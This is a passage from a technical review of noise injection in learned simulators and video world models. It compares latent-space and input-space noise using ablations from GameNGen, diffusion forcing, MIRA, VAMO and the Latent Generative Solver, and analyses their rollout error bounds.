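This has the same form as the limit ε/(1 − L) in the error recursion, but the quantities differ. L is a property of the trained model, while ρ is a property of the ideal one. In the recursion, ε is measured from true states, but B has to hold at the states the rollout reaches, so it includes the effect of distribution shift. Noise may well help by keeping B small around the training data, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

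Training does not guarantee that ρ is below 1 either. Mixing two latent states with the same noise shrinks the distance between them by a factor of 1 − k, but Chen and Deng explain that the rollout uses no noise, so this shrinkage does not happen there. The shrinkage therefore does not show that the model itself pulls states together. If it did, then with k = 1 the next state would not depend on the current one.

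They give a counterexample with a single variable. If x and z are independent with unit variance, the best estimate of x from the mixture y′ = (1 − k)x + kz is y′ multiplied by

(1 − k)/((1 − k)² + k²)

This factor is above 1 for every k between 0 and 0.5, peaking at about 1.21 near k = 0.29, and is exactly 1 at k = 0.5. The mixture shrinks the signal, and the network has to enlarge it again. Training with k between 0 and 0.5 can therefore make a model more sensitive to its input.

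To extend the example to the random noise levels that LGS uses, one can find the single weight that works best across all values of k between 0 and a maximum. The best weight is 1.12 for a maximum of 0.3, 1.13 for 0.5, 1.04 for 0.7 and 0.75 for 1. It falls below 1 only when the maximum is above 0.75. This calculation leaves out the flow and the context. A deep network can also estimate k from thousands of latent values and treat clean inputs differently, so the weights are at most a hint about what LGS learns.

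The theorem also doesn't apply to chaotic systems if the latent state keeps the chaotic behaviour, because an ideal transition that reproduces this behaviour faithfully cannot have ρ below 1 everywhere. Chen and Deng did not measure ρ in any of their experiments.

### What the noise contributed

The experiments are more informative. Chen and Deng trained five models with different maximum noise levels and measured the relative error, averaged over the 16 systems:

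| Maximum k | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error after 1 step | 6.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Error after 5 steps | 15.3% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Error after 10 steps | 23.5% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 21.6% | 18.3% |

The 10-step error fell from 23.5% to 18.3% across the tested range, and the one-step error did not rise, unlike in most input-space noise experiments. More than half of the improvement came between 0.7 and 1. In the linear example, the change from amplifying to damping also falls in this interval, although this could be a coincidence. The best setting was at the end of the range, so emphasising high noise levels even more might reduce the error further.

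Each model was trained only once, which would be a serious weakness in any single comparison. Rollout errors can vary by a third between random seeds, as they did for the plate under load in the study by Bazzi and colleagues. But the 10-step error fell with every increase in noise, and if noise had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 120 chance of the five models coming out in that order. Averaging over 16 systems also makes the result more reliable.

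Chen and Deng also removed other parts of the model, one at a time:

| Version | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Rise in 10-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6.0% | 12.1% | 18.3% | |
| Without noise | 6.5% | 15.3% | 23.5% | 29% |
| Without the context mechanism | 6.9% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 34% |
| Without flow matching | 8.0% | 29.6% | 46.5% | 155% |

The 29% rise is measured against the same noise-free model as in the sweep, so it is not independent evidence. Flow matching mattered about five times as much as the noise, perhaps partly because it also trains the network on unfamiliar inputs, since the points between one latent state and the next may not correspond to real states. The context also partly substitutes for noise, because the network updates it from its own predictions during training. The sweep therefore measures what latent-state noise adds to a model that already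 has other protection, and a plain latent simulator might gain more or less.

The effect of noise also varied between systems, which the averages don't show. Noise cut the 10-step error from 13.4% to 5.1% on one dataset of compressible flow, and from 57.6% to 37.6% on a shallow-water dataset. On two datasets of swirling incompressible flow, it raised the error from 25.5% to 29.8% and from 23.6% to 24.7%. With one run per model, these two increases could be due to chance. They could also mean that a single noise range doesn't suit all 16 systems, as the very different optima for input-space noise would suggest.

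Without noise, LGS would also have lost its lead over large conventional networks. Two networks that predict the measured fields directly, each with about 400 million parameters, had 10-step errors of 19.7% and 23.9%. LGS has about the same total number of parameters, and its error without noise was 23.5%.

Encoding and decoding a true state with the VAE causes an error of about 3%, so LGS could not do better than this even with a perfect predicting network. This lower limit is half of the one-step error, which makes one-step comparisons between versions of LGS less sensitive than they look, but the limit matters little at ten steps.

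### Noise at the decoder's input

Even a stable latent rollout produces slightly wrong latent states. A decoder trained only on exact encodings may turn these small latent errors into large visible ones. Engineers can prevent this by adding noise to the decoder's latent input during training. If the rollout never re-encodes the decoded states, this noise improves only the decoded states and does not affect how errors accumulate.

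Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaWorld*, use both kinds of noise in a simulator that predicts camera images of robots handling objects. They first train the encoder and decoder, adding small Gaussian noise between them so that the decoder tolerates errors in predicted latent states. Then they freeze both and train a network to predict the change in the latent state, adding noise to the latent history. They didn't test the model without either kind of noise, so its good results don't show that the noise helped.

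In the first stage, the encoder is still training when the decoder noise is applied, so it can make that noise negligible by enlarging its output. In the second stage, the target is the difference between two noisy latent states, so what the network learns depends on how their noise is related. If the noise on each is independent, the network can't predict the noise on the later state and learns, on average, to remove the noise on the earlier one. If both states share the noise, it cancels in the difference, and the network learns to carry the error forward. Anyone who copies this design should check whether the code draws the noise separately for each state.

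Meshchaninov and colleagues did vary the strength of decoder noise, in their jointly trained text model:

| Decoder noise | Mauve score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 89.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 |

A noise strength of 4, right next to the best setting, failed completely. The latent states needed to grow further to remain readable, but the denoising loss prevented this, and the decoder could no longer reconstruct the text. This failed run still got the best score on one standard quality measure, which is based on how well another language model can predict the text, because the output had become repetitive.

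The large effect of decoder noise in this table probably doesn't carry over to a frozen encoder. In joint training, decoder noise also forces the latent states to stay large enough to read, which helps prevent collapse. With a frozen encoder, the noise only makes the decoder more tolerant of latent errors, so it should be about as large as those errors are in a typical rollout. An engineer can measure them once the predicting network is trained, then retrain the decoder with noise of that size without changing the rollout itself. Too much noise would blur the decoded fields and raise the reconstruction limit.

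### Sampled latent states and biased errors

Some older models had noisy latent states because they sampled them from a distribution predicted by an encoder. *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, pioneered the use of a VAE to compress what an agent observes, and later recurrent world models such as Dreamer also sample their latent state. The recurrent network therefore trains on varying versions of the same state. This resembles latent-state noise, but the model learns how much randomness to use, and the sampling continues during rollouts, where it can represent uncertainty about what happens next.

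In *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025), Fang, Du and colleagues analyse how errors in the latent state affect such models. They treat the model as a stochastic differential equation, in which the state changes partly at random, and expand the training loss in the size of the error. They distinguish two cases:

- Errors with zero drift, meaning no systematic direction, add terms to the loss. One of these depends on the curvature of the loss and favours solutions for which small disturbances matter little. Fang and colleagues interpret this as an implicit form of regularisation, similar to the effect of deliberate noise.
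- Errors with a drift add further terms that bias the model and can make training unstable.

The error recursion shows why systematic errors are worse than random ones in a rollout. Suppose the model makes an error of 0.01 at every step and L is 1. After 100 steps, errors that all point the same way add up to 1.0, while independent random errors typically add up to 0.1. With L = 0.9, the systematic errors level off at 0.1 and the random ones at about 0.023. Injected noise has zero mean, so it resembles the random errors, but a smaller L limits how much both kinds accumulate.

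Fang and colleagues propose a direct penalty on the Jacobian of the latent model, and test it by adding errors to the encoder's output while an agent learns to control a simulated robot. Without added errors, agents score about 967 on both tasks. The table gives the final scores with them:

| Task and error | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, zero drift | 966 | 43 |
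| Walker, with drift | 912 | 495 |
| Quadruped, zero drift | 889 | 476 |
| Quadruped, with drift | 959 | 33 |

The penalty helped greatly in all four cases, but the results are weaker support for the claim that drift is what makes errors harmful. For the walker, errors without drift did more damage than errors with drift, probably because their variance was so large (5). For the quadruped, the errors without drift had a variance of only 0.1, while those with drift had a variance of up to 5, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of drift from the effect of size.

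These experiments also do not show that modest latent errors are beneficial, which is the paper's most surprising claim. The paper supports this claim experimentally only by analogy with batch size. Models trained on batches of 16 or 32 examples usually performed better on disturbed images than models trained on batches of 8 or 64, but batch size changes the randomness of the training updates, not the errors in the latent state. The evidence that a smaller Jacobian protects a latent model is much stronger, and it agrees with the results for reservoir computers.

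### Flow-JEPA and robustness to visual noise

*Flow-JEPA* (Huo, Song and Luo, 2026) modifies LeWorldModel to learn by flow matching. The original model predicts one latent state at a time and feeds each prediction back as input for the next. Flow-JEPA starts with random latent states for the next five prediction steps and transforms them together into a predicted trajectory, based on the current latent state and the planned actions.

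They tested both models on four control tasks, using clean camera images and images with strong random noise in part of the background. Flow-JEPA raised the average success rate from 86% to 92% on clean images and from 67% to 86% on noisy ones. With 50 attempts per task, the first difference is about 1.9 times its standard error and the second about 4.6 times, so the gain on noisy images is much more certain.

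These results measure robustness to visual noise, not rollout stability. Visual noise enters through the encoder whenever the agent takes a new image, whereas rollout errors come from the predicting network and accumulate as it runs. A model could be unaffected by a noisy background and still diverge after 500 steps. Flow-JEPA predicts only five steps ahead, all at once, before the agent takes another image, so the experiment has no long rollout in which errors could build up.

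Latent-state noise disturbs the current state, which the model will later have to produce itself, whereas Flow-JEPA receives the current latent state without noise and uses randomness only in the starting point for the future states. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of flow matching from that of predicting the whole trajectory at once.

Chen and Deng ran a similar test on LGS by adding noise to the four starting frames of one fluid dataset. At the highest noise level, the 10-step error rose by 0.5 percentage points for LGS and by 4.0 points for a conventional network. They suggest that LGS's error rose less because of the training noise and the VAE, which may filter out noise as it compresses the frames. Running the same test on the version of LGS trained without noise would show how much each contributes.

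## Adding noise to past frames in video and game world models

Video world models predict the next frame of a game, a drive or a robot at work from past frames and an action such as a key press, then use the predicted frame as context for the next prediction. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines interactive models by this loop, in which a user can intervene after every frame instead of giving a single instruction at the start. A session can last thousands of frames, so small flaws can build up.

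### How a diffusion model generates the next frame

Most recent systems of this kind are diffusion models. In training, the model receives a mixture of a true frame and Gaussian noise,

(1 − k) · frame + k · noise

where the noise level k runs from 0 for a clean frame to 1 for pure noise. It also receives k, the context frames and the actions, and learns to recover the clean frame. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise, estimates the clean frame, moves part of the way towards that estimate and repeats this at a lower noise level, often only four times in all. (Some papers count the other way, with 1 for a clean frame. The levels below all count noise.)

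Adding noise only to the frame that the model is generating doesn't protect a rollout, because the context frames are still true frames in training and generated frames in use. To reduce this distribution shift, engineers also add noise to the context frames during training. Most of the systems below feed encoded frames back without decoding them, so this is latent-state noise.

### GameNGen

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, introduced GameNGen, which simulates the 1993 shooting game Doom at 20 frames per second. They adapted an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to predict each frame from the previous 64 frames and actions, which cover just over three seconds. They add noise as follows:

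1. Encode the 64 context frames.
2. Draw a noise level between 0 and 0.7, with every value equally likely, and add that much Gaussian noise to the encoded frames.
3. Divide the range of levels into ten buckets, and give the network a learned code for the bucket that contains the level.
4. Train the network to generate the true next frame. This target doesn't contain the noise, so it needs no separate correction.
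5. In use, choose any noise level for the context, including zero.

To test the noise, they trained a second model without it and compared the two after 200,000 training steps, using 64-frame rollouts from 512 held-out recordings. Only the model trained without noise produced a picture that deteriorated quickly after 10 to 20 frames, at most one second of play. The noise-trained model was much more stable even when they added no noise to the past frames during use, so most of the benefit came from training. Because the comparison covers one noise strength and one pair of models, it shows that this design needed noise, but not that 0.7 is the best maximum.

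### A separate noise level for every frame

GameNGen learns to generate only the last frame of each training example. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) instead gives every frame in a training clip its own random noise level, from clean to pure noise, and trains the network to denoise all of them. The network denoises each frame using only that frame and the ones before it. In a clip with noise levels 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, it has to recover the second frame with help from a nearly clean first frame, and the fourth with help from three earlier frames, the second of which is almost hidden.

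Chen and colleagues describe noise as partial masking, where a clean frame is fully visible and a frame of pure noise is fully hidden. The network therefore learns to work with any mixture of visible and hidden frames. Each frame also serves as both a target and context for later frames, so a clip provides as many training signals as it has frames. Adding noise only to the context frames doesn't provide these extra training signals.

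A network trained this way almost never sees a fully clean context during training, though that is what it will have in use. With 20 context frames and noise levels drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all 20 levels are below 0.1 is 1 in 10²⁰. The network therefore has to generalise from partly clean contexts to fully clean ones. It apparently can, since Chen and colleagues report stable video rollouts well beyond the length of their training clips, where comparison models diverged.

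In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion forcing with one-step training on clean context, which they call teacher forcing. Their models simulate Rocket League, a football game played with cars. Both models had a billion parameters and used the same encoder, batch size and training schedule. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) after four seconds of rollout. FID compares the statistics of image features in generated and real frames, and FVD does the same for short clips. Lower is better for both.

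| Training | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 32.5 | 944 |
| Diffusion forcing | 10.7 | 163 |

FID stayed low and flat with diffusion forcing over a five-minute rollout of about 3,000 predictions. With teacher forcing, it rose sharply after the first four seconds and stayed about ten times higher.

Noise may not account for all of this large gap. Teacher forcing trained the model on one frame per clip, while diffusion forcing trained it on every frame, giving up to 40 times as many predictions for a clip of 40 encoded frames. Hu and colleagues also add noise at level 0.2 to the context in their standard evaluation. If they did so here, the teacher-forced model received noisy context that it had not been trained on.

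A third model, trained on one frame per clip but with noisy context, would have separated these effects. GameNGen was trained this way, although Hu and colleagues list it among models trained on clean context. Their result is therefore good evidence against training on clean context alone, but it doesn't show that diffusion forcing is better than GameNGen's method.

### Which frames to noise

Some context frames are real even when the model is in use, so there is little reason to add noise to them. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates robot arms so that a control policy can practise without a robot. Its model always receives the first frame of the episode, which is a real camera image, and a few recent frames, which it has usually generated itself. During training, *WoVR* adds mild noise to the recent frames and keeps the first one clean.

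They then removed one feature at a time and measured FID over rollouts of three lengths:

| Version | 128 frames | 256 frames | 512 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 20.8 | 27.2 | 36.7 |
| Without context noise | 23.4 | 31.7 | 44.7 |
| Without the first frame | 35.6 | 49.4 | 73.9 |

Removing the noise raised FID by 13% at 128 frames and by 22% at 512, so the noise mattered more in longer rollouts. Removing the first frame had a much larger effect, doubling FID at 512 frames. The test set had only 24 trajectories, and at 256 frames FVD was slightly better without noise (61.7 versus 63.9), so the benefit of noise is less certain than that of the first frame.

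A fixed first frame suits video in which the camera stays in place. In a game or a walk through a building, the camera soon leaves the starting view, and the first frame gives little information about the new surroundings.

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to future frames. They use a simulator, built at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, to train a driving policy on altered versions of recorded drives. Besides past frames, the model receives frames from later in the recording, which show where the drive should end up. These later frames are real both in training and when the simulator is used, so the researchers add noise only to the past frames. In GameNGen, the whole context consists of generated frames after 64 steps, so it makes sense to add noise to all of it.

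### How much noise, and what kind

These noise levels are far higher than those used for physics simulators that predict measured variables, except in the work of Jiang and colleagues, who keep the noise mild. GameNGen uses levels up to 0.7, and Goff and colleagues use levels clustered around 0.5, which is an even mix of frame and noise.

One likely reason is that successive frames show nearly the same scene, so the network can average much of the noise away. If a wall looks the same in 64 context frames with independent noise of 0.7, the average has noise of only 0.7/√64, or about 0.09. With four frames it would be 0.35. A model with a short context should therefore need weaker noise. Averaging doesn't help with a small, fast object, because it is in a different place in every frame, so strong noise will tend to hide balls and bullets before walls.

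The published ablations mostly compare noise with no noise, so they give little guidance on how much noise to add. Drawing a random noise level for each example is a reasonable way to handle this uncertainty, because a single model then learns to handle a range of errors.

Independent noise looks like speckle, while a model's own errors look more like blur, distorted shapes or shifted colours. Shen, Bahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Lyra 2.0*, try to train on corruption that better resembles those errors. Their system generates a walk through a scene from a single picture and a camera path. In a random share of training examples, they add noise at a level between 0 and 0.5 to the encoded past frames, then have the model remove it in a single step. The result replaces the true past frames as context, while the target stays clean.

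One denoising step is too few to restore the frames properly, so they keep some of the model's typical flaws. The method needs only one extra pass through the network, whereas generating the past frames in full would take 35 denoising steps. It falls between adding random noise and training on the model's own predictions. But it always starts from true frames, so it can't reproduce flaws that build up over many predictions, such as a slow change of colour.

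Shen and colleagues tested the system with and without this step on real scenes. Without it, the score for consistent style between the first and last frames fell from 85.1 to 78.0, and the score for following the camera path fell from 63.9 to 53.9. The comparison model had no disturbance, so the test doesn't show whether this step works better than plain noise.

### Whether to give the network the noise level

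A network that receives the noise level can rely fully on clean frames and less on noisy ones. Suppose a value x with standard deviation 1 should stay the same from one frame to the next, and the network receives a noisy copy y with noise of strength σ. The best estimate of x is y/(1 + σ²), which equals y at σ = 0 and about two thirds of y at σ = 0.7.

If the network isn't given the noise level σ, and σ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, the best single factor is 0.86. In a rollout without noise, multiplying by 0.86 at each frame would leave 22% of the value after ten frames. This is the damping described earlier for linear systems, and giving the network the noise level avoids it. The effect should be smaller in practice, because a network can estimate the noise level from thousands of encoded values.

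The drawback is that the model may learn to treat frames labelled "clean" as perfect. During training, those frames are true frames, but in a rollout they are the model's own flawed predictions. GameNGen's buckets probably reduce this problem. If the ten buckets are equally wide, the lowest covers noise levels from 0 to 0.07, so the model has also trained on slightly noisy frames with the lowest label.

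Goff and colleagues deliberately mislabel past frames during training. In 30% of training samples, they add noise to the past frames but tell the network that the noise level is zero, and they compute the diffusion loss only on the newest frame. The network therefore learns that frames labelled clean may contain large errors. At inference, it receives its own predictions without added noise, also labelled as having zero noise, so the labels match those in training. They call this step essential for withstanding accumulated errors but report no measurements without it.

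A builder who wants to adjust the noise after training needs to give the network the true noise level. If the rollout will always use predictions without added noise and label them clean, it is simpler to label some noisy training examples as clean too, which addresses the mismatch directly.

### Whether to keep adding noise in use

Adding noise to past frames during generation hides small flaws in them and makes them more like the noisy frames used in training, but it also hides some correct detail. Hu and colleagues measured this trade-off by adding noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.5 to past latent states during 12-second rollouts. They tested models built on different encoders, all trained with diffusion forcing.

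The amount of noise made almost no difference for most encoders, including the main one, which builds on a frozen, pretrained image network, and one trained from scratch. The exception was an encoder trained to imitate the pretrained network. Its rollouts collapsed towards the end when the context was clean, and adding a little noise prevented this.

The imitating encoder's fragility would have been hard to identify from its results at the standard noise of 0.2. Its FID after four seconds was 15.7, between 10.7 for the pretrained encoder and 22.5 for the one trained from scratch. Accurate reconstructions did not predict good rollouts either. The encoder trained from scratch reproduced individual frames most accurately, but its rollouts were the worst of the three and drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes as those of the pretrained encoder.

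Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, add light noise to the context as a precaution. Their Minecraft model, Dreamer 4, uses a form of diffusion forcing, and they "slightly corrupt" its past inputs during generation so that it can tolerate small flaws in its own frames. They set the "signal level" to 0.1, but the paper defines a signal level of 1 as clean, so 0.1 would mean 90% noise. They probably mean a noise level of 0.1, though it would be safest to check whether the code's value measures signal or noise before copying it.

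Light noise is a sensible default for a model trained with it, because it barely harmed the stable encoders and stabilised the fragile one. Testing a few noise levels requires no retraining. A model trained only on clean context should not receive noise at inference, because the noise would be one more unfamiliar input.

### DIAMOND, a pixel model without context noise

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) presents DIAMOND, a world model that stayed stable without noise on its past frames. DIAMOND predicts the pixels of Atari games, so any such noise would have been input-space noise. It was trained on single steps with clean past frames as context. On Breakout, its rollouts still looked stable after 1,000 frames, even with one denoising step per frame.

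Alonso and colleagues attribute the stability to what the network has to predict. They compared two kinds of diffusion model with the same architecture, trained on the same 100,000 frames of Breakout. In the older kind, DDPM, the network predicts the noise added to a frame. When the input is nearly all noise, the network can do this by copying it, so it learns little about the picture. DDPM's rollouts drifted badly with ten or fewer denoising steps. DIAMOND uses the other kind, EDM, in which the network has to predict the clean frame when the noise is strong. This gives generation a much better start.

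This can't be the whole explanation, because GameNGen's network also has to predict the clean frame at a noise level near 1, yet without context noise its pictures broke down within 10 to 20 frames. Breakout is probably easier to simulate than Doom because it has a fixed view, few objects and almost no randomness.

DIAMOND's results on a harder game support this reading. After training on 87 hours of Counter-Strike gameplay, DIAMOND produced stable rollouts for hundreds of frames, but it was more likely to drift in parts of the map that players rarely visited. Context noise might have helped there, but the published experiments don't test it.

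Noise also doesn't make every pixel model stable. Hu and colleagues trained two pixel versions of their Rocket League model for as long as the encoder and latent model combined. After four seconds, the pixel versions had FIDs of 105 and 81, compared with 10.7 for the latent model. Their pictures turned into warped texture within a second, even though the simpler version had the same training objective as the latent model, including noise on every frame.

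The prediction target also matters in latent models. Hafner and colleagues found that predicting the clean latent state directly worked better for long videos than predicting a velocity, the difference between the clean state and the noise. A velocity contains fine random detail, and small errors in that detail accumulated from frame to frame. But the Rocket League model predicts velocities and was stable for five minutes, so a clean target isn't always necessary. Choosing the target carefully before tuning the noise is worthwhile, because a poor target can make a rollout drift however good the context is.

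### Good pictures and faithful simulation

Most of the measurements above concern picture quality. A rollout can have an excellent FID even if the car turns left when the player steers right, because FID only measures how closely the frames resemble frames from the game. A simulator for training robots or drivers also has to respond correctly to actions.

GameNGen's pictures stayed convincing even as its simulation departed from the original game. On recordings of human play, the typical pixel error rose from 5.6% of the brightness range for the first predicted frame to 11.2% after three seconds of rollout (calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios). Valevski and colleagues explain that small differences in movement speed add up, so the simulated player ends up in a slightly different place. But when ten people compared three-second clips of the simulation and the real game, they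 identified the real game only 50% of the time, even after 5 to 10 minutes of simulated play. This departure may not matter for entertainment, but it matters for predicting what a given sequence of actions would do.

Hu and colleagues measure the response to actions separately. They train a second network to recognise key presses from video, then take the ratio of its performance on a rollout to its performance on a faithful reconstruction of the real clip. A ratio of 1 means that the actions are equally recognisable in both. Their latent model scored 0.91. Of the two pixel models, the one with the better FID had the worse response to actions, 0.49 against 0.61. With more training data, FID soon stopped improving, but the response to actions kept improving.

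The Lyra 2.0 test shows the same conflict for noise. Removing the disturbance from training raised the score for individual frame quality from 43.4 to 47.9, but the camera followed its path less accurately. An engineer who judged by single frames would have removed the step that kept the rollout on course, much as judging by one-step error leads to too little noise in a physics simulator.

Goff and colleagues tested their driving simulator by commanding the car to move half a metre sideways over 25 frames. Averaged over 1,500 rollouts, the car moved in the right direction but not far enough. The real future frames in the context may have pulled it back towards the recorded path. Heavy noise on the past frames could also contribute, because it trains the network to rely less on the frames that show the car leaving its lane. Repeating the test at several noise strengths would distinguish the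 two explanations.

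## Input-space and latent-space noise compared on the evidence

Nobody seems to have published the most direct comparison of the two kinds of noise, which would train the same latent simulator once with noise added before the encoder and once with noise added after it. GameNGen and the Latent Generative Solver both improved with latent-state noise, but neither study tested noise added before the encoder.

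The closest direct comparison, *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), studies models that answer questions about images. Noise on the image worked better on tests of perception, while noise on the latent representation worked better on tests of hallucination and on questions like those in the training data. The noise was meant to make the model try more varied answers during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show which kind of noise is better for stabilising simulators.

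The evidence on simulators is less direct. Some experiments add or remove latent noise without changing the rest of the model. Others compare a latent model with a physical-field model, but usually change the network and the training method too.

### VAMO and the three models it was tested against

The most detailed experiment of the first kind is by Liao and colleagues. Their Variational Autoencoding Markov Operator (VAMO) stays in latent space during a rollout and trains with noise at two points. They compared four models, all trained on single steps:

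- **FNO** is a Fourier neural operator that predicts the next physical field directly.
- **FNO+Noise** is the same network, trained with noise on its internal features.
- **FNO-AE** encodes the first field, predicts in latent space with a Fourier neural operator, and decodes the results. It has no noise.
- **VAMO** has the same encoder, predicting network and decoder as FNO-AE, with noise and one extra loss term.

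A training example for VAMO works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current field into a latent state and chooses a noise strength for every latent value. Random noise of that strength, smoothed over neighbouring grid points, is the "encoder noise".
2. The predicting network moves the noisy latent state forward by one step. A small extra network chooses the strength of a second, smoother noise on the result, the "transition noise".
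3. The decoder turns both noisy latent states back into fields, and the loss penalises their squared differences from the true current and next fields.
4. The encoder also processes the true next field. An alignment term penalises the difference between the distribution it produces and the distribution that the predicting network produced.

In use, VAMO encodes the first field once and runs without noise.

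FNO+Noise tests hidden-feature noise rather than input-space noise, because the network recomputes the disturbed features at every step. Its noise strength was fixed in advance, at 0.02 for two of the benchmarks and 0.1 for the third, whereas VAMO learns its noise strengths. The published smoothing filter also weakens the noise, reducing a nominal strength of 0.1 to roughly 0.01 at each point on a 64 × 64 grid. VAMO's lead over FNO+Noise therefore doesn't show that latent noise is better than noise on the physical field, or even better than well-tuned hidden-feature noise.

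### Results on three fluid benchmarks

The first benchmark is the one-dimensional Euler equations, which describe compressible flow without friction, solved on domains of four different lengths. The second is a two-dimensional compressible flow. The third is a two-dimensional incompressible flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, with three viscosities and either random or wave-shaped forcing.

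The test rollouts were much longer than the training recordings. For the first two benchmarks, the models were trained on recordings of 15 and 10 steps and tested over 100 steps. For the incompressible flows, they were trained on recordings of 10, 12 and 8 steps and tested over 50, 30 and 20 steps respectively. The table gives the error over the whole rollout, relative to the size of the true field.

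| Test | FNO | FNO+Noise | FNO-AE | VAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, length 5 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| Euler, length 10 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Euler, length 15 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Euler, length 20 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 1.07 | 0.056 |
| Compressible flow | 0.376 | 0.418 | 0.253 | 0.057 |
| Viscosity 10⁻³, random forcing | 0.145 | 0.038 | 22.3 | 0.020 |
| Viscosity 10⁻³, wave forcing | 0.070 | 0.069 | 5.62 | 0.056 |
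| Viscosity 10⁻⁴, random forcing | 0.407 | 0.299 | 2.69 | 0.040 |
| Viscosity 10⁻⁴, wave forcing | 0.357 | 0.341 | 1.19 | 0.120 |
| Viscosity 10⁻⁵, random forcing | 0.299 | 0.409 | 0.599 | 0.084 |
| Viscosity 10⁻⁵, wave forcing | 0.299 | 0.345 | 0.672 | 0.147 |

(For FNO at length 20, 0.104 is the average of the three published field errors. The printed average is 0.110, which doesn't match them.)

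VAMO had the lowest error in all 11 tests. Its advantage came late in the rollout, and its error in the early steps was sometimes higher than the direct models'. FNO-AE was worse than plain FNO in seven of the tests, often by a wide margin, so moving the prediction into latent space did not stabilise FNO.

Hidden-feature noise lowered the error in six tests and raised it in five. Its effect on the incompressible flows depended on viscosity. It cut the error from 0.145 to 0.038 in the most viscous flow with random forcing, and raised it from 0.299 to 0.409 in the least viscous. Low-viscosity flows contain more fine detail, which noise can blur. Liao and colleagues used the same noise strength at all three viscosities, so weaker noise might have avoided the increase in error.

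### Which parts of VAMO matter

On the two less viscous flows, Liao and colleagues also trained versions of VAMO that each lacked one part. FNO-AE belongs in the same table because it has VAMO's architecture but neither noise nor alignment.

| Version | 10⁻⁴, random | 10⁻⁴, wave | 10⁻⁵, random | 10⁻⁵, wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VAMO | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.084 | 0.147 |
| Without transition noise | 0.037 | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
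| Without encoder noise | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.174 |
| Both noises, no alignment | 7.02 | 6.38 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| No noise, no alignment (FNO-AE) | 2.69 | 1.19 | 0.599 | 0.672 |

Latent noise lowered these errors only when combined with alignment. With alignment, encoder noise cut the error by 16% to 71%. Without alignment, adding both noises to the latent model made its error 2.6 to 29 times larger. Transition noise changed the error by less than 10% in either direction.

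The published spreads measure variation across test trajectories, not across training runs with different seeds. The effect of alignment is far too large to be chance. Encoder noise helped in all four tests, but its smallest gains could be within the variation between training runs.

None of the versions tested uses alignment with no noise at all. The version without encoder noise still has transition noise, and its error of 0.137 is a twentieth of FNO-AE's. Alignment may therefore provide most of the benefit by itself. Testing this would require a small change to the loss, because VAMO's alignment term compares two probability distributions and becomes infinite or undefined when they have no width. The squared distance between the two latent states could replace that term.

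### Why alignment may be necessary

VAMO's latent state is larger than the field it represents. On the incompressible flows, the encoder turns 4,096 values into 65,536, so at any latent state there are at least 61,440 independent directions in which a small change leaves the decoded field the same, to first order. A loss on decoded fields provides almost no training signal for correcting errors in these directions, even if the training noise covers them. The rollout still feeds these errors back into the model, and they can grow until they affect the decoded field. Alignment compares latent states directly, so it penalises errors in every direction.

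The alignment term also affects how much noise the model chooses. For a single latent value, let s be the encoder noise on the true next state, α the transition noise, and d the distance between the predicted and true latent values. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

ln(α/s) + (s² + d²)/(2α²) − ½

The alignment term is smallest when α² = s² + d², where it equals ½·ln(1 + d²/s²). This minimum is 0.35 if the encoder noise s equals the prediction error d, and 2.3 if s is ten times smaller than d. Alignment therefore rewards noise that is at least about as large as the model's own errors. Without alignment, the model can usually lower its loss by reducing the noise.

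That can't fully explain why the model failed without alignment, because turning off its noise would have made it behave like FNO-AE, and it did much worse. The noise also appears to have remained active. At a viscosity of 10⁻⁴ with random forcing, an error measure that includes the field's gradients was 31.9 for FNO-AE but 2.1 for the version with noise and no alignment. The noise seems to have suppressed errors in fine detail but not the growth of large-scale errors. At 10⁻⁵, however, this measure was also worse with the noise.

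A latent simulator doesn't need a separate alignment term if its loss compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the true next state, because that comparison already aligns the two. The Latent Generative Solver trains this way with a frozen encoder, and noise improved its rollouts. Adding latent noise is risky when the model's only loss is on decoded fields.

Tauberschmidt and colleagues also found that stability depended on the target. They trained their model on a single simulated flow in three ways: without noise, with sideways noise and an uncorrected target, and with the same noise and a corrected target. Over 64 frames, the version with the corrected target was the most stable under all three ways of running the model. Because they used only one training sequence, the experiment tests whether the model returns to a known path, not whether it can simulate a new flow. The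 result still supports the view that noise needs a target that specifies how to remove it.

### What VAMO's rollout bound proves

Liao and colleagues prove a bound on VAMO's rollout error. With every quantity replaced by its largest value over the rollout, it has the same form as the error recursion:

e(n) ≤ M·(η + cκ)·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) + δ

- e(n) is the root-mean-square error of the decoded field after n steps.
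- L and M are the Lipschitz constants of the predicting network and the decoder.
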